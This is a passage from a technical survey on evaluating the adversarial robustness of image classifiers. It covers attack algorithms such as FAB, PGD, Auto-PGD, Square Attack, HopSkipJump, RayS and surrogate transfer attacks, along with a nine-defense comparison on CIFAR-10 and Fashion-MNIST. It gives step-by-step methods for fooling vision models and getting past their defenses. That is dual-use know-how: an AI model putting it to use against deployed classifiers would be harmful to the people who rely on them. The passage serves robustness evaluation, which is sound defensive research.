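The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), builds on DeepFool. At each step it approximates the boundary by a flat surface and projects both the current point and the original picture onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections:

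x_{t+1} = (1 − a) · proj(x_t) + a · proj(x).

The second term keeps the search close to the original image, which DeepFool cannot do. When the label changes, FAB moves partway back towards the original and continues searching. At the end, three more search steps shrink the best change it found. A random restart begins at half that change's distance from the original, so later runs concentrate on the region where a smaller change could be found.

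FAB and PGD can fail on different models. On a 2019 network by Wang and Zhang, Croce and Hein measured 31.19% robust accuracy under a targeted version of FAB and 33.61% under their best PGD variant. On a network with a discontinuous activation function, targeted FAB failed on every image, while the PGD variant reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 32.34%. FAB is also unsuitable for randomized defenses because it returns points almost on the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the classifier can restore the correct label.

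One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each picture, and so a curve of robust accuracy against ε. But as Dong and colleagues point out, that distance may exceed the limit. The evaluator must count a picture as broken only if its change is within the limit, or even a robust model will seem to have an accuracy near zero. The attack must also minimize the same norm that the limit uses. EAD may change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so its failure to fit an L-infinity limit is little evidence that a model is robust there.

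### Steps, step size and restarts

PGD needs enough steps to cross the permitted set, which is 2ε wide, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. Durgule's 20 steps of 0.25ε cover 5ε. MIM's original setting, T steps of size α = ε/T, covers only ε, which is just enough to reach the edge from the original picture if every step goes the same way.

When the loss stops rising during an attack, more steps of the same size won't help much, but a different step size still might. Evaluators often take a flat loss curve as a sign that they have used enough steps, and Durgule gives this as his reason for thinking 20 steps sufficient. However, a signed step always moves a pixel value by the full α, so near a maximum the attack keeps jumping over it and the loss levels off below the peak. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes on two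 MNIST and two CIFAR-10 models. Whatever the step size, the loss tended to level off below the values their own method found.

On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the step size makes a modest difference. Croce and Hein attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with PGD on cross-entropy, using 100 iterations and five restarts. Robust accuracy was 44.93% with a step of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε. On the Wang and Zhang network, attacked with a different loss, the same three step sizes gave 61.40%, 53.79% and 38.23%. Testing only the smallest step would have overestimated that network's robustness by at least 23 percentage points.

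A step of 2ε is large enough to carry a pixel value from anywhere in its permitted range to the edge or beyond. After projection, each value with a nonzero gradient sits at exactly plus or minus ε from its original value (unless the valid pixel range stops it earlier), so the attack only visits corners of the permitted set. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search, which works better than small steps along the gradient when a defense has made the gradients unreliable. That makes 2ε worth one extra run. If it beats the small steps by a wide margin, the model's gradients are probably masked.

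*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws the step size at random, so it doesn't have to be chosen. The paper reports better results than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation, and presents random step sizes as a substitute for restarts that takes less computation.

A restart repeats the attack from a new random point. To test how much restarts could help, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures. The runs ended at distinct points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that PGD finds about as high a loss as any gradient-based attack, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

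The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. The strongest of six PGD variants reduced its accuracy to 44.81%, and AutoAttack only lowered that to 44.04%. The conjecture has failed badly for other defenses, because PGD works only if it can compute the gradient of the loss and if raising the loss leads to a wrong label. More restarts don't fix either problem, and they can be very inefficient even on a sound model. Qin and colleagues evaluated their 2019 defense with 180 restarts of 200 iterations and reported 52.81% accuracy under attack, while AutoAttack reached 52.84% with far less computation.

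### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size. The attack starts with large steps to explore the permitted set and switches to smaller ones when progress stalls.

1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take an ordinary PGD step from the starting point.
2. At every later iteration, compute an ordinary PGD step z, then combine it with the previous move: x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1})). Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
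3. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. The first comes after 22% of the budget, and the gaps then shrink by 3 percentage points each time, down to a minimum of 6. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest recorded loss has not improved since.
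5. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss and continue from there.

The second condition in step 4 detects when the attack is cycling without progress. The loss may rise on most steps, drop sharply and rise again without passing its earlier highest value, which the first condition alone would miss. At a limit of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 levels. If the attack halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is a sixteenth of a level.

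The iteration budget N affects the whole attack because all the checkpoints scale with it. A 1,000-iteration run spends longer exploring, so its loss at iteration 100 is lower than a 100-iteration run's, though its final loss is higher. Evaluators therefore can't stop a long run early and report it as a short one.

### The loss function

An attack can maximize any quantity that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Croce and Hein compare three such losses. In the formulas below, i ranges over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The last two columns give each loss for a picture whose correct class has the highest of three logits.

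| Loss | Formula | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j) | 0.143 | 0 after rounding |
| Carlini–Wagner | −z_y + max z_i | −2 | −200 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish in 32-bit arithmetic, for the reason given in the first section. The Carlini–Wagner loss and its gradient become 100 times larger, which does not change a signed step, although Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat this loss too. The DLR loss divides one difference of logits by another, so the factor of 100 cancels. This loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified picture and is positive only when the picture is misclassified.

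Croce and Hein found this effect in a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 test images with 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy at a limit of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in turn. PGD became effective only after they rescaled the logits.

Changing the loss has the same effect. On the full test set, attacks using cross-entropy left this network at 78.94% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, with every step size and with Auto-PGD. PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced it to 40.21%. Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, which was nearly right. Rechecking their result with standard PGD would have raised the estimate by more than 35 points and made it less accurate.

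Croce and Hein then compared the losses and step rules on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, 31 of them on CIFAR-10. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows mean robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
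| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Auto-PGD also beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with Carlini–Wagner and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Auto-PGD's advantage is consistent but small, averaging between about 0.8 and 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy gives a larger gain of over four points.

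Two of the 43 models account for nearly two thirds of the average difference between cross-entropy and Carlini–Wagner under fixed-step PGD. One is the Atzmon network, and the other is a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues, which kept 85.72% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.53% under Carlini–Wagner. On Mądry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses, leaving 44.81% accuracy, compared with 45.77% for Carlini–Wagner and 46.30% for DLR. No loss is strongest on every network, so an evaluation needs cross-entropy and at least one of the other two.

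Croce and Hein prefer DLR to Carlini–Wagner because it fails less badly. When they compared the best attack for each loss, Carlini–Wagner was up to 21 points worse on some models and never more than 5 points better. That comparison assumes the evaluator has tried several step rules. With plain PGD at a step of ε/10, DLR reduced the Atzmon network's accuracy to 57.45% and Carlini–Wagner reduced it to 40.37%, so Carlini–Wagner did better by 17 points. DLR is a safe choice with Auto-PGD but less safe with a small fixed step.

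### Target classes

An untargeted attack with the Carlini–Wagner or DLR loss pushes the picture towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and that class may not be the easiest to reach. A targeted version tries one wrong class t at a time and counts the picture as broken if any attempt produces a wrong label. For this purpose Croce and Hein changed the DLR loss to

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

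With the old denominator, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the correct class had the largest logit and the target class the third largest, so its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth largest logits avoids this.

Croce and Hein compared five restarts of the untargeted attack with nine runs of the targeted attack, one for each target class. The targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 46.03% to 44.28%, and that of a 2020 defense by Kim and Wang from 48.41% to 35.93%. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain some of the smaller gains but is unlikely to explain the 12-point one. On MNIST the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine models, by up to 1.41 points. Fashion-MNIST has the same image format as MNIST, and Croce and Hein did not test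 it, so evaluators should run both versions there.

MALT, which Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir published in 2024, chooses target classes by ranking them with a distance estimate like DeepFool's instead of by their logits. This helps on datasets with a hundred or a thousand classes, where trying every class would take too long. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, nine targets cover every wrong class, so a better order can save time but cannot by itself make the attack succeed on more images.

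Newer evidence also supports the move away from fixed step sizes. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations, and none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. They also scored two implementations of Auto-PGD on ImageNet by how close each came to the smallest L-infinity changes that any attack had found. The implementation that uses the DLR loss by default scored 97%, and the one that defaults to cross-entropy scored 39.1%. A paper that reports "Auto-PGD with 100 iterations" without naming the loss omits a setting that can matter more than the number of iterations.

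## Attacks that do not need the defense's gradients, and a test of nine defenses on both datasets

Gradient masking can stop the attacks in the previous section, so a benchmark also needs attacks that work from the defense's outputs or its training data. These attacks assume a weaker attacker, but their successes also count against the defense in the white-box setting, because any misclassified picture they find within ε is still misclassified when the attacker has the weights.

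### Attacks that see the scores

A score-based attacker can submit any picture and see the score of every class. The attacker can then estimate the gradient one entry at a time by raising a pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the scores. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a full estimate takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, enough for only one step of the attack. An early attack called ZOO saves queries by estimating only some of the entries, but *FP-ZOO*, a paper that builds on it, notes that ZOO may still need hundreds of thousands of queries.

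Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on the gradient altogether. Their attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. As *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes it, the attack minimizes L = z_y − max z_k, which is the Carlini–Wagner loss with its sign reversed. Under an L-infinity limit the steps are:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts its pixel values by +ε or −ε at random.
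2. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.
3. Place the square at a random position. Inside it, replace the current change with +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each colour channel, and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
4. Query the classifier. If L has fallen, keep the new picture, and otherwise return to the old one.
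5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The Square Attack always changes the picture by the full amount permitted. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) attributes the square shape to convolutional networks, whose filters process small patches of neighbouring pixels. A 9-pixel-wide square covers about 8% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so one query tests a change to 243 values. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L-infinity attack. They also report higher success rates than white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks. The Square Attack is the only black-box attack in AutoAttack.

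Step 4 depends only on whether L went up or down, so masked gradients don't matter. Multiplying all the logits by 100, which made cross-entropy gradients vanish in the first section, leaves every such comparison unchanged. This holds only if the attack reads the logits. If it reads probabilities that the computer has rounded to exactly 1 and 0, the search can't detect small improvements. Mahmood and colleagues note more generally that a form of gradient masking can neutralize score-based attacks. An evaluator who has the model can avoid the rounding problem by passing the logits to the attack.

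SimBA, also from 2019, is simpler still. It goes through a set of perpendicular directions, such as the individual pixel values, in random order. In each direction it adds a step of size s and keeps the result if the probability of the correct class falls; otherwise it tries subtracting s. Because the directions are perpendicular, k accepted steps add up to an L2 change of s√k. With s = 0.2, six accepted steps give 0.49, just within the usual L2 limit of 0.5. SimBA therefore suits L2 limits. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, a single pixel value can move so little that most queries would achieve almost nothing.

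### Attacks that see only the label

If the classifier returns only its final label, most small changes to a picture leave the output unchanged. Label-only attacks therefore start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Like other minimum-distance attacks, they give a distance for each picture, which the evaluator compares with ε.

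HopSkipJump first finds the decision boundary by binary search along the line between the wrong picture and the original. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of that line. At the boundary it adds B small random changes u_b, queries each one, and records φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average

v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

points roughly towards the side where the label is wrong. HopSkipJump takes a step along v, searches again for the boundary between the new point and the original, and repeats.

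RayS, designed for L-infinity limits, searches among directions d in which every entry is +1 or −1, instead of estimating a direction from samples. It looks for the direction with the smallest distance r at which x + r·d gets a wrong label. At each step, it flips the signs in a block of pixels and makes a single query at the best distance so far. If the label is still right, the new direction is no better and RayS drops it. It makes further queries, in a binary search for the new distance, only if the label is wrong. The blocks start large and get smaller, like the squares in the Square Attack.

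Queries add up to a lot of compute in a benchmark, even when each one is fast. With a budget of 5,000 queries per picture, attacking a full test set of 10,000 pictures can take 50 million runs of the classifier for each model.

A randomized defense can give different answers to the same picture, so one wrong answer during a binary search can discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. The Square Attack can keep a change that seemed to help only because of the defense's randomness. Mahmood and colleagues cite earlier work that found even a little Gaussian noise on the input may be enough to stop query attacks.

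### Attacks through a surrogate

An attacker can run any gradient attack on a surrogate classifier, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. The resulting images fool the defense to the extent that it makes the same mistakes as the surrogate.

In the simplest version, the attacker trains the surrogate on the original training data with the original labels and never queries the defense. One set of attacked pictures then serves for every defense in the benchmark. A stronger version, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, trains the surrogate on labels from the defense itself, so that it learns the defense's particular errors. Mahmood and colleagues implemented it like this:

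1. Query the defense for the label O(x) of every training picture x that the attacker has, and discard the original labels.
2. Train the surrogate on these pictures and labels.
3. Shift each picture according to x_new = x + λ · sign(∇s(x)), where s is the surrogate's score for the class O(x).
4. Query the defense for the labels of the shifted pictures, train the surrogate again, and repeat.
5. After the last round, run a gradient attack on the surrogate and submit the results to the defense.

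Step 3 takes its gradient from the Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of every class score with respect to the picture. The shifted pictures are used to train the surrogate, so they don't have to fool either model. Each picture is shifted in the direction in which the surrogate's score changes fastest, so its new label shows whether the defense's output changes there too.

The study used λ = 0.1, or 25.5 levels out of 255, and four rounds of training. If each round adds the shifted pictures to the old ones, as in Papernot's original algorithm, the training set doubles every time. An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures then trains the last surrogate on 400,000 pictures, while one who starts with 1% of them trains it on 4,000.

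Defenses that reject suspicious pictures catch attacked pictures and also make the surrogate harder to train, because the attacker has less data. Mahmood and colleagues left rejected pictures out of the training set because an untargeted attack on a surrogate with an extra "rejected" class could produce pictures that the defense rejects. They leave open whether a modified attack could use the rejections.

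### Nine defenses under one test

Mahmood and colleagues used these two surrogate attacks to compare nine defenses that other researchers had mostly tested against white-box attacks. Their study first appeared in 2020, and the journal version in 2021.

Four of the defenses change the picture before classifying it. ComDefend compresses and reconstructs it with two networks. Feature Distillation uses modified JPEG compression. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen transformations, such as swirling, zooming and added noise, in a random order. The number in a name like BaRT-4 is the maximum number of transformations. The Distribution Classifier randomly resizes and pads many copies of the picture, then uses a second classifier to classify the resulting set of outputs.

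Three of the defenses are ensembles. ADP trains three networks so that their predictions for the wrong classes differ. Error Correcting Output Codes (ECOC) gives each class a code word and trains four networks to predict the parts of that code word. Buffer Zones (BUZz) gives each network its own fixed, secret transformation and rejects an image unless all the networks agree. BUZz-8 has eight networks and BUZz-2 has two.

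The Odds Are Odd (Odds) adds noise to copies of a picture and rejects the picture if the noise changes the logits in an unusual way. k-Winner-Take-All (k-WTA) replaces the network's activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer. This makes the network discontinuous, which masks its gradients.

The undefended networks were a ResNet56 with 92.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 with 93.56% on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the defenses use the same architectures. The L-infinity perturbation limit was 0.05 (12.75/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 (25.5/255) on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 limit is about 1.6 times the usual 8/255.

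Each surrogate attack used FGSM, BIM, MIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and EAD, in both targeted and untargeted form. One attacker had all the training data but never queried the defense. The others trained their surrogates on the defense's labels, starting with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data.

The results are differences from the undefended network. For a defense i, the gain is

Aᵢ = Dᵢ − V,

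where Dᵢ is the defense's accuracy on the attacked pictures and V is the undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. A gain of zero means that the defense achieved nothing, and a negative gain means that it made matters worse. Mahmood and colleagues call gains below 25 percentage points marginal. They justify that threshold with the case where V is about 40%, since a gain of 25 points then makes the attack fail more than half the time.

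The table gives the gains under untargeted MIM, the strongest of the methods against the undefended networks, when the surrogate was trained on all the training data with labels from the defense. For BaRT, it shows the best version on each dataset. The first row contains accuracies, and the other rows contain differences from it in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
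|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 25.9% | 93.6% | 11.1% |
| BUZz-8 | −17.1 | +66.7 | −15.8 | +80.9 |
| Odds | −21.4 | +31.9 | −18.1 | +2.4 |
| BaRT-4 / BaRT-6 | −17.7 | +18.4 | −15.4 | +30.6 |
| Feature Distillation | −21.5 | +13.8 | −8.2 | −4.3 |
| ComDefend | −4.3 | +8.4 | −0.5 | +7.4 |
| Distribution Classifier | −9.6 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| ECOC | −3.7 | −3.0 | −1.4 | +7.4 |
| ADP | +1.5 | −11.2 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
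| k-WTA | −5.3 | −12.4 | −0.5 | −4.8 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 points under each of the six attack methods, targeted or not, at this level of training data. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. If the attacker has 75% of the Fashion-MNIST training data instead, ECOC becomes a third exception on that dataset, with a gain of 27.5 points under targeted MIM.

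No defense gained more than 25 points without losing substantial clean accuracy. BUZz-2 had the best tradeoff, gaining 49.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 62.0 on Fashion-MNIST while losing about 8 points of clean accuracy on each.

The result for k-WTA is the clearest argument for running black-box attacks. Its designers had claimed that it also resisted attacks through a surrogate better than ordinary networks do, but under such an attack it kept only 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half as much as the undefended network. Masking the defense's gradients does not stop this attack, because it uses the surrogate's gradients, which are ordinary. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the shortfall to differences between two software libraries, which lowered k-WTA's clean accuracy, but a loss of 5 points on clean pictures can hardly explain a gap of 12 points under attack.

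### How much the choice of attack mattered

The same undefended network can look almost defenseless or almost invulnerable, depending on which method the attacker runs on the surrogate. The table shows the undefended networks' accuracy under the six untargeted methods. "Original labels" means the attacker makes no queries, and "network's labels" means the attacker has all the training data and trains the surrogate on the network's answers.

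| Method | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10, network's labels | Fashion-MNIST, original labels | Fashion-MNIST, network's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.3% | 33.4% | 42.9% | 23.4% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 12.3% |
| MIM | 38.4% | 25.9% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| PGD | 45.5% | 37.4% | 37.4% | 11.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.3% | 98.6% | 91.4% | 96.1% |
| EAD | 91.9% | 98.7% | 90.5% | 93.9% |

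Without queries, untargeted MIM left the CIFAR-10 network with 38.4% accuracy, while Carlini–Wagner left it with 92.3%, barely below its clean accuracy. Carlini–Wagner is a strong white-box attack, but it transfers poorly here because it looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so the picture ends up just across the surrogate's boundary. The defense's boundary is in a slightly different place, and the picture usually hasn't reached it. MIM changes the picture as much as the limit allows, which leaves a margin for the difference between the two classifiers. Raising κ, the setting that controls how far the wrong class must lead, could give Carlini–Wagner a similar margin.

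FGSM, the weakest method in a white-box test, did better than PGD on CIFAR-10 with both surrogates. PGD's extra steps can exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD did better than FGSM. White-box rankings are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a surrogate attack.

Targeted attacks had much less effect. Targeted MIM with all the data and the network's labels left the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 77.7%, compared with 25.9% for the untargeted version. A defense paper that reported only targeted Carlini–Wagner through a surrogate could claim 99.1% on CIFAR-10 for an undefended network.

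The table's figures for attacks with and without queries may not be comparable, because the attacks seem to have started from different sets of pictures. Under untargeted Carlini–Wagner with queries, the undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 98.6%, although its clean accuracy is 92.78%. An attack can't plausibly raise accuracy by six points, and the network has no detector that could explain the rise. The attack most likely started only from pictures that the network already classified correctly. Without queries, the network scored 92.3%, which is close to its clean accuracy, so that attack seems to have started from an unfiltered set. Feature Distillation's results fit the same pattern. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 21.5 points below the undefended network's, and under untargeted Carlini–Wagner it trailed by 24.8 points without queries but by only 2.0 points with them.

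If so, the two attackers' figures cover different sets of pictures. The fall from 38.4% to 25.9% under MIM would understate how much the defense's labels help the attacker, since the first figure includes pictures the network misclassified before any attack. In a separate comparison on Fashion-MNIST, with 1,000 pictures for each defense and the same surrogate architecture, training the surrogate on the defense's labels raised the success rate of untargeted MIM by at least 20 points against seven of the nine defenses. The increase was smaller against BaRT and BUZz-2, and the attack became slightly weaker against BUZz-8.

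### How much the attacker's data mattered

The gain Aᵢ also hides something, because it can never exceed 100 − V. When the attack is weak, V is high and no defense can gain much. Adding V back to the gains gives the accuracies themselves. These are the CIFAR-10 figures under untargeted MIM, with surrogates trained on the defense's labels:

| Share of training data | Undefended | ECOC | BaRT-10 | Odds | BUZz-8 |
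|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 93.3% | 46.8% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 41.4% | 38.9% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 28.1% | 41.8% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 22.9% | 39.1% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 22.9% | 38.2% | 57.8% | 92.6% |

BUZz-8's accuracy falls steadily, from 99.3% against the weakest attacker to 92.6% against the strongest. Its gain over the undefended network rises from 20.0 to 66.7 points only because the undefended network loses accuracy faster.

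How much data the attacker has can also reverse the order of two defenses. ECOC leads BaRT-10 by 46.5 points when the attacker has 1% of the data, but trails it by 15.3 points when the attacker has all of it. BaRT-10 classifies only about 48% of clean pictures correctly, so its accuracy has little room to fall. ECOC has high accuracy on clean pictures but loses almost all of it once the attacker has a good surrogate. Testing only a weak surrogate would therefore have put ECOC ahead, even though BaRT-10 is more accurate against the stronger attack.

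Attackers needed much less data on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The undefended network's accuracy fell to 47.5% when they had 1% of the training set and to 13.5% when they had 25%, and more data made little further difference. The larger perturbation limit on Fashion-MNIST may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

Averaged over the five shares of training data, Odds gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST. Odds looks for traces that attacks leave in the logits, and it must be calibrated on known adversarial examples. Mahmood and colleagues calibrated it on PGD examples with limits of 0.005 and 0.015, far smaller than the 0.05 and 0.1 of the attacks that followed. This mismatch was proportionally larger on CIFAR-10, so although it might weaken the defense, it doesn't explain why Odds failed only on Fashion-MNIST.

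BaRT seems to work better on Fashion-MNIST mostly because the metric is improvement over an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that BaRT's transformations damage CIFAR-10 pictures too much, and BaRT-10's clean accuracy of 48% supports this. But under untargeted MIM with all the data, the best version's accuracy was 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and 41.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The gain was larger on Fashion-MNIST because the undefended network's accuracy was only 11.1% there, compared with 25.9% on CIFAR-10.

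### What the study leaves open

The study's main strength is that it tested every defense under the same limit, with the same surrogate architecture and attack methods, which makes its results easier to compare than nine figures from nine papers. Its evidence against the seven weaker defenses is also strong. The high scores of the other two are less conclusive, since they show only that these attacks failed.

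The attackers were fairly weak. Every surrogate had the same small architecture, with four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 256 units, and was used to imitate a ResNet56, a VGG16, or up to eight networks with secret transformations. Adversarial examples transfer best between similar classifiers, so a defense can score well simply because the surrogate is a bad copy of it. All six attack methods also ran on the same surrogate, so a bad copy weakens all of them.

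Mahmood and colleagues left out query attacks because such attacks do badly against even a little randomness. This is a fair reason for leaving them out against BaRT, the Distribution Classifier, Odds and ComDefend, which all use randomness, but it doesn't apply to the other five defenses. RayS, for instance, needs only labels and could have attacked BUZz directly. The attack would count as successful only if BUZz assigned the image a wrong class instead of rejecting it.

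The scoring also favours detectors. An attack on BUZz or Odds succeeded only if the defense gave a wrong label, so a rejected picture counted as a success for the defense. This is reasonable for attacked pictures, since rejection may well be the right response, but BUZz-8's 92.6% is therefore not a robust accuracy in the sense of the first section. Robust accuracy in that sense can't exceed clean accuracy, which for BUZz-8 is 75.65% on CIFAR-10. BUZz-8 fails to label nearly a quarter of ordinary test pictures correctly, either because it rejects them or because all its networks agree on a wrong label.

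Another reason for caution about BUZz is that three of the study's four authors had proposed it in 2019, and the study takes its surrogate architecture and attack settings from that paper. BUZz came out far ahead, but it was designed against the kind of surrogate attack used to test all the defenses. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the new study did add attackers with less data. Other researchers would still need to confirm the result with another kind of attack.

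The other defenses had less help from experts. BaRT's code had not been published, so Mahmood and colleagues rebuilt it from its developers' advice and adapted it from ImageNet to much smaller images. Feature Distillation also came from ImageNet and needed new settings. For CIFAR-10, they chose these arbitrarily from among the better combinations. Some of these low scores may be due more to the adaptation than to the original defense.

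The study also excludes adversarial training because it can be combined with almost any of the nine defenses and would obscure what each contributes. That reasoning is sound, but the exclusion removes the defense most readers would want as a reference point. As a result, the tables don't show whether BUZz-8 is better than an ordinary adversarially trained network.

The gains and losses of one or two points for ADP and the Distribution Classifier could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points.

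### Later evidence on BaRT

Later papers tested BaRT more closely with white-box attacks. Its designers had claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, based on an attack that approximated the transformations' gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) shows that this approximation was ineffective and made BaRT look too robust, and repeats the evaluation with exact gradients wherever a transformation has them. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reports 29% accuracy for BaRT on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack designed for it, and still counts it among the few defenses that keep some robustness under such attacks.

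That 29% is below all of BaRT's results under untargeted MIM in the nine-defense study, which range from 38% to 44% on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate had all the data. The tests differ in more than the attacker's knowledge, so that knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap in this direction is expected, because white-box attacks are usually stronger when the attacker can get good gradients. Surrogate attacks are useful when a defense masks its gradients, because they can expose its weakness.

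### Stronger black-box attacks

The nine-defense study's best method, MIM, dates from 2017, and black-box attacks have improved a good deal since. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks under common conditions, in 14,950 separate evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They name these as the strongest:

| Attacker's access | Strongest overall | Strongest random search |
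|---|---|---|
| Class scores | MCG | Square Attack |
| Label only | CISA | RayS |
| Surrogate, untargeted | SIA | – |
| Surrogate, targeted | Bayesian Attack | – |

MCG and CISA both use a surrogate to find a promising direction and queries to the real target to correct it. Zheng and colleagues consider this combination the most promising approach for both kinds of query attack. Mahmood and colleagues' strongest attacker also had queries and a surrogate, but used the queries to train the surrogate and never checked an adversarial image against the defense before submitting it.

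SIA improves transfer by applying several random transformations to different parts of the picture before computing the surrogate's gradient, which makes the attack depend less on the quirks of one network. Using several surrogates helps further. The best pair of techniques that Zheng and colleagues tried, SIA with a method that combines the logits of several well-trained surrogates, had an average success rate of 78.5% over the target models. They also found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. Testing an adversarially trained target with only ordinarily trained surrogates will therefore tend to overestimate its robustness, so the evaluator should include at least one adversarially trained surrogate.

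Zheng and colleagues chose the best attacks from results on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 was the target of the query attacks and the surrogate for the transfer attacks. They also tested CIFAR-10, but not Fashion-MNIST, and most of their target models had ordinary training. The order may therefore change on small images or against a defense that filters its input. The Square Attack and RayS are still worth including in a benchmark, whatever their exact rank, because neither needs a surrogate. They can't fail because of a poorly trained one, and their results don't depend on how much training data the evaluator gave the attacker.

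## Combining attacks into a suite

No attack described so far is the strongest against every defense, so a benchmark runs several and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Picking the few strongest attacks isn't enough, because strong attacks often succeed on the same images.

### What to look for in an attack

Suppose a classifier labels ten test pictures correctly, and the evaluator runs three attacks on each. A cross means that the attack made the classifier mislabel the picture.

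| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| Attack B | | | | × | × | × | × | × | | | 50% |
| Attack C | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| All three | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | 20% |

Attacks A and B are equally strong, but they succeed on different images and together reduce accuracy to 20%. Attack C is the strongest of the three on its own, but adding it to A and B doesn't lower accuracy further, because A or B already succeeds on every image that C does.

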